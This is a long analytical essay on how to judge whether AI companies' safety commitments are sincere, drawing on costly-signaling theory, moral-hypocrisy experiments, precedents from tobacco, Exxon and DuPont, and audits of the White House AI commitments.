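Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They give private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk, but think these still carry a little information, since officials who stress the same goals for years may shift other governments' beliefs somewhat.

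Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, is stricter about AI developers. She argues that explicit ethical commitments "do not and cannot on their own serve as signals of ethical intent", because a statement signals good conduct only if the companies that make it reliably behave well. She also warns that a signal may stop working once people know how others use it. If regulators began to trust companies with large safety teams, for instance, some companies might just change their engineers' job titles. But she advises against treating every misleading signal as deliberate deception, since a company may send one without intending anything by it.

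A costly signal is a statement or action that an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with a model of education. If able people find a degree easier to earn than others do, employers can treat the degree as evidence of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful.

The condition for a signal to separate the two types of sender is simple. Let B be the gain from being believed, and let C be the net cost of the signal, meaning its cost minus any benefit it brings apart from being believed. The signal separates them when

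C for the sincere sender < B < C for the insincere sender.

Suppose an AI company would gain $100 million from contracts and lighter oversight if people believed its safety commitments, and it can signal sincerity by letting outsiders test its models and publish the results. (These figures are invented too.) A sincere company might lose only $40 million, because it would have run most of the tests anyway. An insincere company might lose $150 million, because the testers would expose its shortcuts and force it to delay products. Only the sincere company would agree. If the testers were lenient and the insincere company would lose only $80 million, both would agree, and the public couldn't tell which was sincere. If the tests were so burdensome that the sincere company would lose $120 million, both would refuse, so refusal would not be a sign of bad faith.

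A convincing signal therefore doesn't have to hurt the honest sender. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state's signal is credible when sending it would leave a dishonest state worse off on balance. A company with nothing to hide, for example, may lose very little by opening its records, so people who look for painful sacrifices may overlook this good evidence.

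### Four kinds of costly signal

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied this theory to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The report used a classification from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts signals by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the final cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

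Tying hands means making a commitment that brings a penalty if broken. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. A company that intends to keep such a commitment expects no penalty, so these commitments attract honest companies. But a commitment is only as good as the penalty for breaking it, and the $1 million per violation that California can seek under SB 53 is small for a company with billions in revenue. Bad publicity could cost more, if customers notice and care.

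Sunk costs are ones the sender pays at once and can't recover, whatever it does afterwards. CSET lists large investments in facilities for testing AI systems as an example. Patell and Guest find a serious weakness in such signals when the sender is promising restraint. The money is gone whether or not the sender keeps its promise, so spending it doesn't change what the sender will want to do later. An insincere sender may also gain more from being trusted than a sincere one does, since it plans to exploit the trust, and it would then be willing to spend at least as much. They are writing about a state that might come to dominate all others, but a company hoping to dominate a market could reason the same way. Testing facilities also help a company build better products, so not all of the money is sunk.

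CSET also puts licensing and registration requirements in this group. Compliance seems to be poor evidence about any one company, because every company has to comply. Campaigning for a requirement would reveal more about a company than complying with it.

The sender also bears installment costs whatever it does, but it bears them in the future. In Quek's example of a nuclear base on an ally's territory, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is a series of installments. For AI, CSET suggests tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers, and continued verification of AI systems. Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic would bring installment costs for as long as the access lasted. But a company can often stop bearing these costs, so it may also need to tie its hands before anyone believes that it will continue.

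The last kind, reducible costs, are costs that the sender incurs now and can recover by doing what it said it would. Quek compares this to packing your bags before you threaten to move out. The packing is wasted effort if you stay but saves you time if you go. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can better understand. The example is imperfect because a company could recover the money through better products without keeping any particular safety promise. Patell and Guest's proposal is closer to the definition. A government would put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. An AI company could likewise leave a large deposit with an independent trustee, who would return it only if auditors found that the company had kept its promises.

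Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory. Each read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more credible to participants only at the high level, while reducible costs did so even at the low level. The experiments did not test whether these judgments were correct, and people may judge a promise of restraint differently from a threat.

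Outsiders may also misjudge what a signal costs. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. An official might consider a two-month delay trivial even though it lost the company its largest customer to a rival, or admire a delay that the company needed anyway to fix its software.

### Why reassurance is difficult

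Most research on costly signals concerns threats, but an AI developer that makes a safety commitment is trying to reassure people. Yoder argues that states find it harder to reassure others than to convince an enemy that they will fight.

A state whose power is growing has good reason to behave well for now, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with US-led institutions. A China with friendly intentions would have done so, but so would one that planned to challenge the United States later and did not want to provoke opposition while it was weak. American observers therefore couldn't learn much about its long-term aims from its good behavior. The same may be true of an AI company that cooperates while it still needs licenses, investors and public tolerance. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which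 the people in charge may be replaced or may come to want different things once they have more power.

Reassurance can also be risky for honest states. A peaceful country that disarms to calm one neighbor becomes more vulnerable to another. Similarly, fear of less careful rivals can deter even a sincere AI company from slowing down alone. Honest states and companies may then send only weak signals, which dishonest ones can easily copy. Yoder adds that well-meaning states sometimes contribute little because another state is already contributing. In the late nineteenth century the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained an open world economy, and the British found it hard to tell whether the Americans shared their aims. A small AI company that does little safety research may just be relying on research that larger companies publish.

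Even a clear act of cooperation or defiance may have several possible motives. Yoder lists four for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. Americans would worry about some of these much more than others, and China has an incentive to claim the least worrying. An AI company that withholds a model might fear that people will misuse it, but might also lack the computing power to serve customers or want to stop rivals from copying it. The company would prefer people to believe that it fears misuse.

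The evidence is mixed on how far the public would punish a broken promise of restraint. Yoder cites experiments in which people punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or didn't punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite a more recent survey experiment whose author concluded that fear of public punishment can make assurances credible. AI companies can make credible promises more easily than states because a court can enforce a contract or a statute against them.

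Yoder thinks reassurance is possible, and mentions one remedy that seems to suit AI regulation. A state can take limited precautions against a rising power regardless of how that power behaves, so the rising power gains less by pretending to be friendly. Similarly, if inspectors visit every large AI company, a company can't avoid inspection by seeming trustworthy.

### What the disguise reading has to rule out

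A determined critic can attribute any of these signals to self-interest. The critic can say that a company released a model quickly for revenue, or held it back for the sake of its reputation, or, if its reputation suffered too, acted for long-term gain. The philosopher Karl Popper objected to Freud's and Adler's psychological theories on similar grounds. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child, and remarked that either theory could explain both men equally easily. Popper thought this was a weakness, because a theory that fits whatever people do can't predict what they will do.

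The odds rule shows what is wrong with explaining everything this way. A strategic company's probabilities of keeping and breaking a promise must add up to one. If a critic says after a kept promise that any clever company would have kept it, and after a broken one that any greedy company would have broken it, the critic is in effect giving both outcomes a probability close to one.

Critics can test the disguise reading only if they state beforehand what a company that cared only about money or power would not do. Such a company would not knowingly keep a promise that cost it more than it could hope to regain through sales, recruitment or friendlier regulation. It would not take expensive precautions that no customer or official could ever discover. Its leaders would not spend private meetings worrying about a danger they thought was small, or lobby for a rule that hurt them more than their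 competitors. Any of these actions would be evidence against the disguise reading but would not refute it, because companies miscalculate and a cynical executive may overestimate the value of a good reputation. A critic who suspects a long-term plan should therefore say what return the company expects and roughly when. Otherwise, the critic can learn nothing from the real sacrifices that some AI developers have made.

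The disguise reading implies that the company would have acted the same way if its leaders had thought the danger slight. It is easy to confuse this with the much weaker claim that companies always have some interest in what they do, which is nearly always true.

Defenders of the companies should also be able to say what would change their minds. Anthropic's "race to the top" reasoning can justify either holding a model back, which shows concern for safety, or releasing it quickly, which gives a careful company more influence. Someone who believes Anthropic is sincere should therefore be able to describe a release that would count as evidence against that belief.

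To his credit, Sacks named his test in advance when he issued his dare. He said that a refusal would settle the matter, but he could learn much more from an acceptance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sincere company would refuse to slow down alone with probability 0.8, because it fears less careful rivals, and a strategic company would refuse with probability 0.95. If the two kinds of company are equally likely at first, a refusal lowers the probability that the company is sincere only to 46%, while an acceptance raises it to 80%.

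### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sometimes one group supports a law for moral reasons and another supports it for commercial ones. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, favored them because the laws shut down legal competitors for a day. Yandle, an economist and then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had been puzzled to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally even feared their repeal.

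Yandle developed the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that social regulation lasts when both moral campaigners and businesses demand it. The campaigners give politicians a respectable public reason to support it, and the businesses provide some of the money. He also suggested looking for commercial influence in the details of a rule. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. In 1977 Congress required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove pollution from smoke, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did producers of dirty coal, because plants now had less reason to buy clean coal. Yandle's other clues include exemptions for existing businesses, stricter limits for new ones, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result.

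A business can profit from a rule that is also good policy, so its profit doesn't show whether the rule was needed. When restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, lumber prices rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but its first-quarter profit rose 81% to $86.6 million.

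Several proposals for regulating AI have both principled and self-interested supporters. In July 2026 Altman called for an American-led international forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for such a process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported a donation to Public First, a group that backs the sort of candidates many safety advocates want. Leading the Future, a political committee with billionaire backers, planned to spend $125 million supporting candidates who prefer lighter rules, and its donors may also have commercial reasons.

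Yandle's clues give different results for different AI rules. A law that made every developer improve its models at the same pace could protect the current leaders much as an exemption for existing businesses would, which is Sacks and Gurley's complaint. SB 53, by contrast, puts its main duties on the largest developers and so spares most newcomers. But the clues are better evidence of who gains from a rule than of why a company supports it, because a sincere company might also propose rules it already knows how to follow.

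The order of events can be evidence of motive. In 1998 American corn growers defended a subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, by saying that it would reduce global warming. Yandle describes them as "desperate to deflect the challenge" that the subsidy faced in Congress. Their interest in the subsidy came first, and they took up the moral argument when they needed it. As Alexander points out, several AI executives voiced their fears about AI before they had companies to promote, which is some evidence that they didn't invent the fears for commercial purposes. It is much weaker evidence about why they support the bills they do now.

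Yandle remarks that once you know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere. He even counts the European Union as a bootlegger because it wanted American companies to pay more to cut their emissions. If he is right that nearly every lasting regulation has commercial backers, good and bad laws would both have them, so finding some behind an AI safety law should hardly change anyone's opinion of it.

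### Do motives matter if words bind?

Some political theorists think the search for motives is a distraction. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) compares the convention that wrote the American constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 with the French assembly that began work on a constitution in 1789. Delegates who wanted something for selfish reasons often had to argue that it was good for everyone. Elster thinks this changed what they could ask for, and calls the effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Someone who defends a rule on principle looks opportunistic if he abandons it as soon as it hurts him. And if a proposal suits its author too perfectly, people notice the self-interest, so he has to give something up to be believed.

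This pressure is stronger in public. The French assembly debated in front of spectators, whereas the Philadelphia convention met behind closed doors. The Athenian envoys at Melos likewise met in private when they put aside talk of justice. But publicity also makes it harder to change position. James Madison later said that if the Philadelphia delegates had committed themselves in public, they would have felt obliged to defend views they no longer held. An AI company might similarly keep a badly chosen safety threshold because critics would call any change a retreat.

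Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, advise researchers to study what people say, in which settings and to which audiences, rather than pursue "unanswerable questions about actors' motives." They focus on rhetorical coercion, in which a speaker uses an opponent's public commitments to leave the opponent with no answer the audience would accept, so that the opponent gives way without being persuaded. Sacks attempted this with his dare, using the companies' own warnings to demand that they slow down. Safety advocates can do the same when a company departs from a published policy, whether or not the company meant the policy when it wrote it.

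If-then commitments are especially useful for this purpose. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains that companies can adopt them voluntarily and regulators may later enforce them. People who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what a company should do if it appears, and they needn't agree about the company's motives. Under SB 53, even a framework that a company wrote purely for show has some legal force.

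This argument is good where outsiders can see what a company does and can penalize it. But motives matter where scrutiny stops. Developers still choose many of their own thresholds, and outsiders see little of how companies use unreleased models. Psychologists have studied a small version of this problem in the laboratory by letting people seem fair without having to be fair. The problem could become much larger if a company's AI systems made it so rich or powerful that fines and bad publicity no longer deterred it. A strategic company might then drop its commitments, while a sincere one would have some reason to keep them.

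Knowing a company's motives today would still not be enough, because of the type shift problem. A sincere founder may retire, lose control to investors or change with success. Patell and Guest consider a stronger commitment, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, in which a state makes it extremely difficult or impossible for itself to do what others fear. They admit that this would be hard with AI, partly because other countries would have to verify that no secret system existed. An AI company could do something similar on a smaller scale by giving an independent body a legal veto over its releases that later executives could not revoke.

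While scrutiny lasts, the most useful evidence about motive may come from matters that no rule yet covers and few people are watching.

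## Tests of moral language in experiments and in other industries

Psychologists can observe how people behave in a situation that no rule covers and nobody seems to be watching. They usually either remove the observer, so that people can cheat undetected, or supply an excuse, such as not knowing whom a choice will hurt. The stakes stay the same, so someone who wants a fair result for its own sake should behave much as before, while someone who mainly wants to look fair should become more selfish.

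### Flipping a coin in private

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three small studies in which the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked 80 female undergraduates each to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. One task was easy and could win a raffle ticket, while the other was dull and won nothing. The students decided alone, and the experimenters told them that the other person would never know that anyone had chosen. In the first study, 16 of 20 took the easy task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral.

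In the second study, the experimenters provided a coin and suggested that flipping it would be fair. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten took the good task. Honest flips would give the good task to nine or more students out of ten only about once in 93 tries. As Sie (2015) notes in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, 90% of the students who didn't flip the coin also took the good task, so the coin didn't help the other participants. But the students who used it thought better of their choice. On a nine-point scale of how moral that choice had been, those who took the good task after using the coin gave themselves an average of 7.11, against 3.56 for those who took it without using the coin.

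In another version, the experimenters said the other participant would learn how the student had decided. 80% of the students used the coin, but they still took the good task about as often as before. An AI company under public scrutiny might likewise add a review board and keep releasing the same models.

The students might have fooled themselves about which side of the coin meant what. The researchers labelled the two sides to rule this out, and the results didn't change. Students who won honestly might also have pushed up the average rating, so Batson secretly watched the flips in a 2002 follow-up. According to Sie, students who flipped the coin and then ignored the result still rated themselves at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for students who took the good task without flipping.

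A mirror on the wall had a much larger effect. Earlier research had found that people cheat less when something makes them aware of themselves, and with a mirror in the room, students who flipped the coin no longer got the good task suspiciously often. But *Moral Hypocrisy*, a 1999 paper from the same group, reported an exception. If nobody had mentioned fairness before the choice, students who faced a mirror adjusted their standards to fit their behavior. Four of them said that taking the good task was the most moral thing to do. This is a modest reason to value safety policies that companies write before they face an expensive decision, since a standard is harder to adjust once it is public.

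Sie doubts that the students who simply took the good task did anything wrong. If two people spot an expensive bracelet on the ground at the same moment, they have an equal claim to it, but someone who finds it first owes nothing to a person who arrives later. The students were lucky enough to be the ones deciding, and the experimenters may have suggested the idea of an equal chance to them by talking about fairness. In her view, people care so much about morality that they will endorse a principle they don't live by and then deceive themselves about their motives. This seems a good objection to the first study, but it is less convincing about students who chose to flip a coin, lost, and took the good task anyway.

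Later researchers have found the same pattern, though not always to the same degree. Lonnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, used money instead of tasks in three studies with 256 participants. Irlenbusch (2013) gave the counts in a seminar summary. Of 64 people who had money to divide, 26 chose to flip a coin, and all 26 got the result that favored them, which honest flips would produce about once in 67 million tries. Only four of 32 other participants chose a coin when they couldn't rig the result. The researchers concluded that the hypocrites were managing other people's impressions rather than deceiving themselves, since they would use a coin only if they could ignore the result.

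Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, got mixed results from three larger online studies. In one, a computer made the draw and always assigned the longer of two tasks, but 88% of the people who used it took the shorter task anyway. People seemed to cheat less in the other two studies, where they flipped their own coins. In the larger of these, whose plan the researchers published in advance, 607 Americans could take a five-minute arithmetic task, take a twenty-minute one, or flip a coin. About 53% took the short task without flipping. Another 242 said they would flip, and 69% of them then chose the short task. If half of the flippers really won, about four in ten of the losers cheated. The other six in ten did fifteen extra minutes of arithmetic for the same pay, although nobody could have caught them cheating.

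The same study found that people who said being moral was important to them were less likely to openly take the short task. But once they had chosen the coin, they seemed to cheat as often as everyone else when others couldn't see.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested the effect of an excuse. They used a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money two people receive and the other has no say. Participants chose between A and B in one of these two games:

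| Choice | Game 1: decider / other person | Game 2: decider / other person |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

When 19 deciders knew that they were playing Game 1, 74% gave up a dollar so that the other person would get four more. Another 32 deciders knew only that they were equally likely to be playing either game, and could click a button to find out which, free of charge. As Spiekermann (2013) recounts in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those chose A. Among the deciders in this second group who were playing Game 1, whether or not they clicked, only 37% made the generous choice, half the rate in the first group.

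Choosing A is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which game it is. The other person gets $3 on average either way, so A brings the decider an extra dollar at no expected cost to anyone. But it looks bad to decline free information that might have shown that A would cost the other person money. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

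Clicking a button takes a little effort, so some people may not have clicked simply because they were lazy or impatient. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed that explanation by having participants open one of two folders. Both took the same effort to open, but only one revealed the other person's payment. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The study had 54 students, half of them deciders. Generous choices in the first game fell from 78% to 22% when deciders could avoid learning the other person's payment.

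The effect is smaller on average across many experiments. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people had the information.

People may also stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants divided money between themselves and a charity. The chance to stay ignorant made generous choices about 12 percentage points less common, much as in earlier work. The same people then divided money between two charities, with nothing to gain themselves. Almost as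 many stayed ignorant (20%, against 23% when their own money was at stake), some even when the information would have shown that one option was plainly better. By comparing each person's choices across the different settings, the researchers estimated that only 21% of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake behaved as if they wanted an excuse. Others seemed inattentive or reluctant to face a difficult choice.

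Some AI companies have promised extra safeguards for any model that passes a danger threshold. This gives them an incentive not to test too hard, because a result they never get can't oblige them to add safeguards. But a company may also skip a test because its staff are rushed. To help tell the two apart, an auditor could borrow the comparison between charities and check whether the company also skips tests that don't affect whether it can release a model. If it does, carelessness is a more likely explanation than strategy.

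Spiekermann offers a more charitable reading of the original game. Some participants may sincerely believe that fairness demands a sacrifice only when they know that someone will lose by their choice. They would then be following a lenient rule rather than pretending to follow a strict one. He still thinks people ought to find out whether someone will lose when doing so is easy and could prevent harm.

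*No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* extended the idea to people who could take bribes and did not find the effect. If participants don't think it very wrong to take a bribe in a game, they don't need an excuse. Dictator games may also be a poor guide to generosity in general. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested nearly 200 deciders and found that far fewer gave money away when they could also take some from the other player. People seem to judge what is decent partly by the choices they have, so percentages from one game shouldn't be taken as a measure of how many people are sincere.

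### Deceiving yourself first

The coin-flip experiments suggest that many hypocrites know what they are doing, but one evolutionary theory predicts that others don't. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. A conscious liar may look nervous and has to keep track of both the truth and the lie, while someone who believes the false story avoids both problems.

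Experimenters have tested part of this theory by giving people a reason to be persuasive. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave participants an intelligence test and told some of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those participants became more confident about their scores, and the added confidence helped them convince people. Soldà, Ke, von Hippel and colleagues (2020) found the same two effects. They also found that some of the confidence arose because participants, when they could look for information about their performance, looked in ways that were likely to bring good news.

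AI executives have to persuade investors, recruits and officials almost every week that their company is careful. If these results apply to them, trying to persuade others would tend to make the executives believe it themselves and influence which evidence they ask to see.

The results on lying itself are mixed. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* found that observers overrated people who overrated themselves. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, people told each other lies and truths face to face, and those more prone to self-deception seemed less credible. Overconfidence also differs from self-deception, since someone who overestimates a test score may just be wrong, whereas self-deceivers must in some sense also register the truth. And most of these experiments concern people's opinions of their abilities, which may work differently from their opinions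 of their motives.

An experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, is closer to the moral question. Pairs of participants stuffed the same number of envelopes, but Konow arbitrarily credited them at different rates. The participant with the higher rate then divided the money and kept 59% on average. Next, Konow asked these deciders to divide money between two strangers who had been in the same positions. They now had nothing to gain, but 39% of those whose choices he could interpret still favored the stranger with the higher rate. People who hadn't first divided money between themselves and a partner split the strangers' money equally. Some of the deciders had apparently persuaded themselves of a principle that suited them and then applied it to others in good faith.

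Konow could detect this because his control group had no stake in the answer. An executive who argues that the safest course is for a careful company to stay ahead may believe it as honestly as Konow's deciders believed in their principle. Asking equally well-informed people who have nothing to gain from that belief what they think can help show whether self-interest has shaped it.

### From individuals to companies

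Most participants in these experiments made anonymous choices over small stakes and never saw the other person again. Companies deal with the same customers and regulators for years, so they have more reason to protect their reputations and could lose much more money if they don't. A company's decisions also involve many people. In the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues, 61% of participants were generous whether or not they could avoid the information, 19% were selfish both times, and only 17% became selfish when ignorance was possible. A company's behavior may therefore depend on which of these types of people are in charge of the decision.

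Some features of companies make the problem worse. An individual has to avoid unwelcome facts alone, while a company can divide its work so that nobody who decides on a release reads the worrying test results. Spiekermann notes that people can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. But a company also employs engineers, lawyers and auditors who may object, and their objections leave written records.

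Researchers can't test the same company with and without an observer, but they can look for records of what a company knew or did when it didn't expect outsiders to see. Such records eventually turned up in several industries.

### Cigarettes and climate change

In January 1954 most of the big American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to help pay for research on smoking. In 1963 the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote privately, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies nevertheless told a congressional committee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

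That spring, reporters and researchers received papers that a paralegal had copied from Brown & Williamson's files. Lawsuits by Minnesota and other states then forced the companies to release millions more pages. The federal government sued in 1999. In 2006, 52 years after the Frank Statement, Judge Gladys Kessler found in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. She wrote that they had sold cigarettes "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". Her ruling relied heavily on the companies' own documents.

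The Justice Department also investigated the seven executives for perjury but never charged them. They had sworn only to what they believed, and documents that show what a company's scientists and lawyers knew may not show what its chief executive had persuaded himself to believe.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, compared the global warming projections that Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, which made them about as good as those of independent scientists at the time. The average projection was 0.2 degrees Celsius of warming per decade. Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed such projections as resting on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation.

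Journalists found many of the internal papers in 2015, in archives and through former employees, nearly four decades after the earliest projection. It also took decades before the forecasts could be checked against real temperatures. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public, and its scientists published a good deal of their work in journals. But the company's public statements expressed much more doubt than its own research justified.

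### Promises from a whole industry

A gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a program that committed its members to improving their environmental and safety performance. Members had to join but faced no real penalty for doing little to meet that commitment.

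King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested Responsible Care, the program the chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster, with data on more than 3,000 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They could do this without leaked company documents because Congress, also reacting to Bhopal, had required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the industry association. Members polluted more than comparable companies at the start and improved more slowly than non-members during the program. King and Lenox suspected that weak performers had joined to benefit from its reputation.

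The program may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that it made accidents about two-thirds less likely at members' plants. Members may have kept this part of their promise better because it also served their own interests. An explosion damages the company's own plant and workforce, while emissions mostly harm other people.

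In August 2019, 181 members of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, signed a statement declaring a "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders", including workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies to say who had approved the signing. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they reported that 47 of the 48 companies that answered had signed without a vote of the board, which normally decides on major policy changes.

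In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita reviewed governance guidelines, shareholder filings and other documents from more than a hundred companies whose executives had signed the statement. Most had kept rules that put shareholders first and still paid directors in ways that rewarded a higher share price. Establishing this took only about two years, because public companies must publish many of these documents. The documents show fairly clearly that the statement changed little. They are weaker evidence that the executives were insincere, since several companies told shareholders that they had always treated stakeholders well and had nothing to change.

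### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The next year DuPont said in newspaper advertisements that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer.

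This was an if-then commitment, much like those in the AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, and for thirteen years DuPont disputed that the condition had been met. It opposed stricter American rules and cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, and countries agreed to them in Montreal in 1987. When three senators asked the company to honor its promise, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated parts of the world. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

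By then DuPont also had commercial reasons to support a ban. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont expected to profit by selling replacements at higher prices, and that an international agreement would bind its foreign competitors too. No confidential record has settled how much each reason counted. The public record of dates and letters supports mixed motives, since DuPont resisted for years while the evidence was incomplete and substitutes were unattractive, then acted within weeks once the evidence was strong and it could stay in business without CFCs.

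A strictly worded condition would have made it harder for DuPont to argue for so long about whether the evidence was good enough. An AI company that promises to act if a model shows "serious" danger leaves itself the same room to argue. The ban helped the ozone layer whatever DuPont's motives were.

### What corporate archives leave out

People who expect AI companies to turn out like the tobacco companies are relying on an unusual sample. Outsiders usually see a company's confidential papers because of a lawsuit or a leak, and both happen most often when people suspect wrongdoing. A company that kept an expensive promise, or quietly dropped a dangerous product, seldom has to hand over its files.

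Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 companies make safety promises and 20 of them are insincere. Lawsuits make public the files of 10 insincere companies and 4 of the other 80. People who read those files may conclude that 10 in 14 such promises, or 71%, are insincere, when the real figure is 20%.

The archives can also make companies look better than they were. Companies that conceal things well may never face a lawsuit, and some destroy documents or keep them confidential by routing them through lawyers. Some lawsuits also fail to confirm the suspicions behind them. In 2019 a New York judge ruled for ExxonMobil after the state accused it of misleading investors about how it accounted for the costs of climate regulation, even though the state had obtained millions of pages from the company.

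Cigarette makers and Exxon publicly played down dangers that their own experts took seriously, whereas AI executives often warn the public of danger. The disguise reading therefore implies that the executives' private papers should show less concern than they express in public. Papers that showed them more worried in private than in public would point to a different fault, closer to Exxon's. Lawsuits have begun to bring out AI companies' documents, and readers should allow for how they came to light.

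The studies of Responsible Care and the Business Roundtable largely avoid the selection problem, because the researchers could examine companies without waiting for a scandal. Apart from the fall in accidents, they found little sign that unenforced promises changed what companies did. To make a similar comparison for AI, researchers would need the same records from companies that made a promise and companies that didn't. The incident reports that SB 53 requires from every large developer could have helped, but the state is to publish only anonymized summaries, which can't be used to compare companies.

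## Audits of whether developers do what they promised

Since 2024 several groups have checked whether AI companies did what they promised. These auditors mostly see what the companies choose to publish, so a poor result may mean either that a company did nothing or that it did something and didn't disclose it.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 signatory companies on each one. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as they stood at the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports didn't count, so each company largely controlled its own score.

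The seventh commitment, on risks to society, became four indicators. The scores of four companies show how this worked:

| Indicator | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowers its trust and safety teams | Yes | No | No | No |
| Advances AI safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advances privacy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protects children | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
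| Score for the commitment | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The White House did not define what counted as protecting children or advancing privacy, so Wang and colleagues had to decide. For the first indicator, they asked whether a company named a relevant team and documented that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers doubted whether commitments this broad mean much.

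The average score across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

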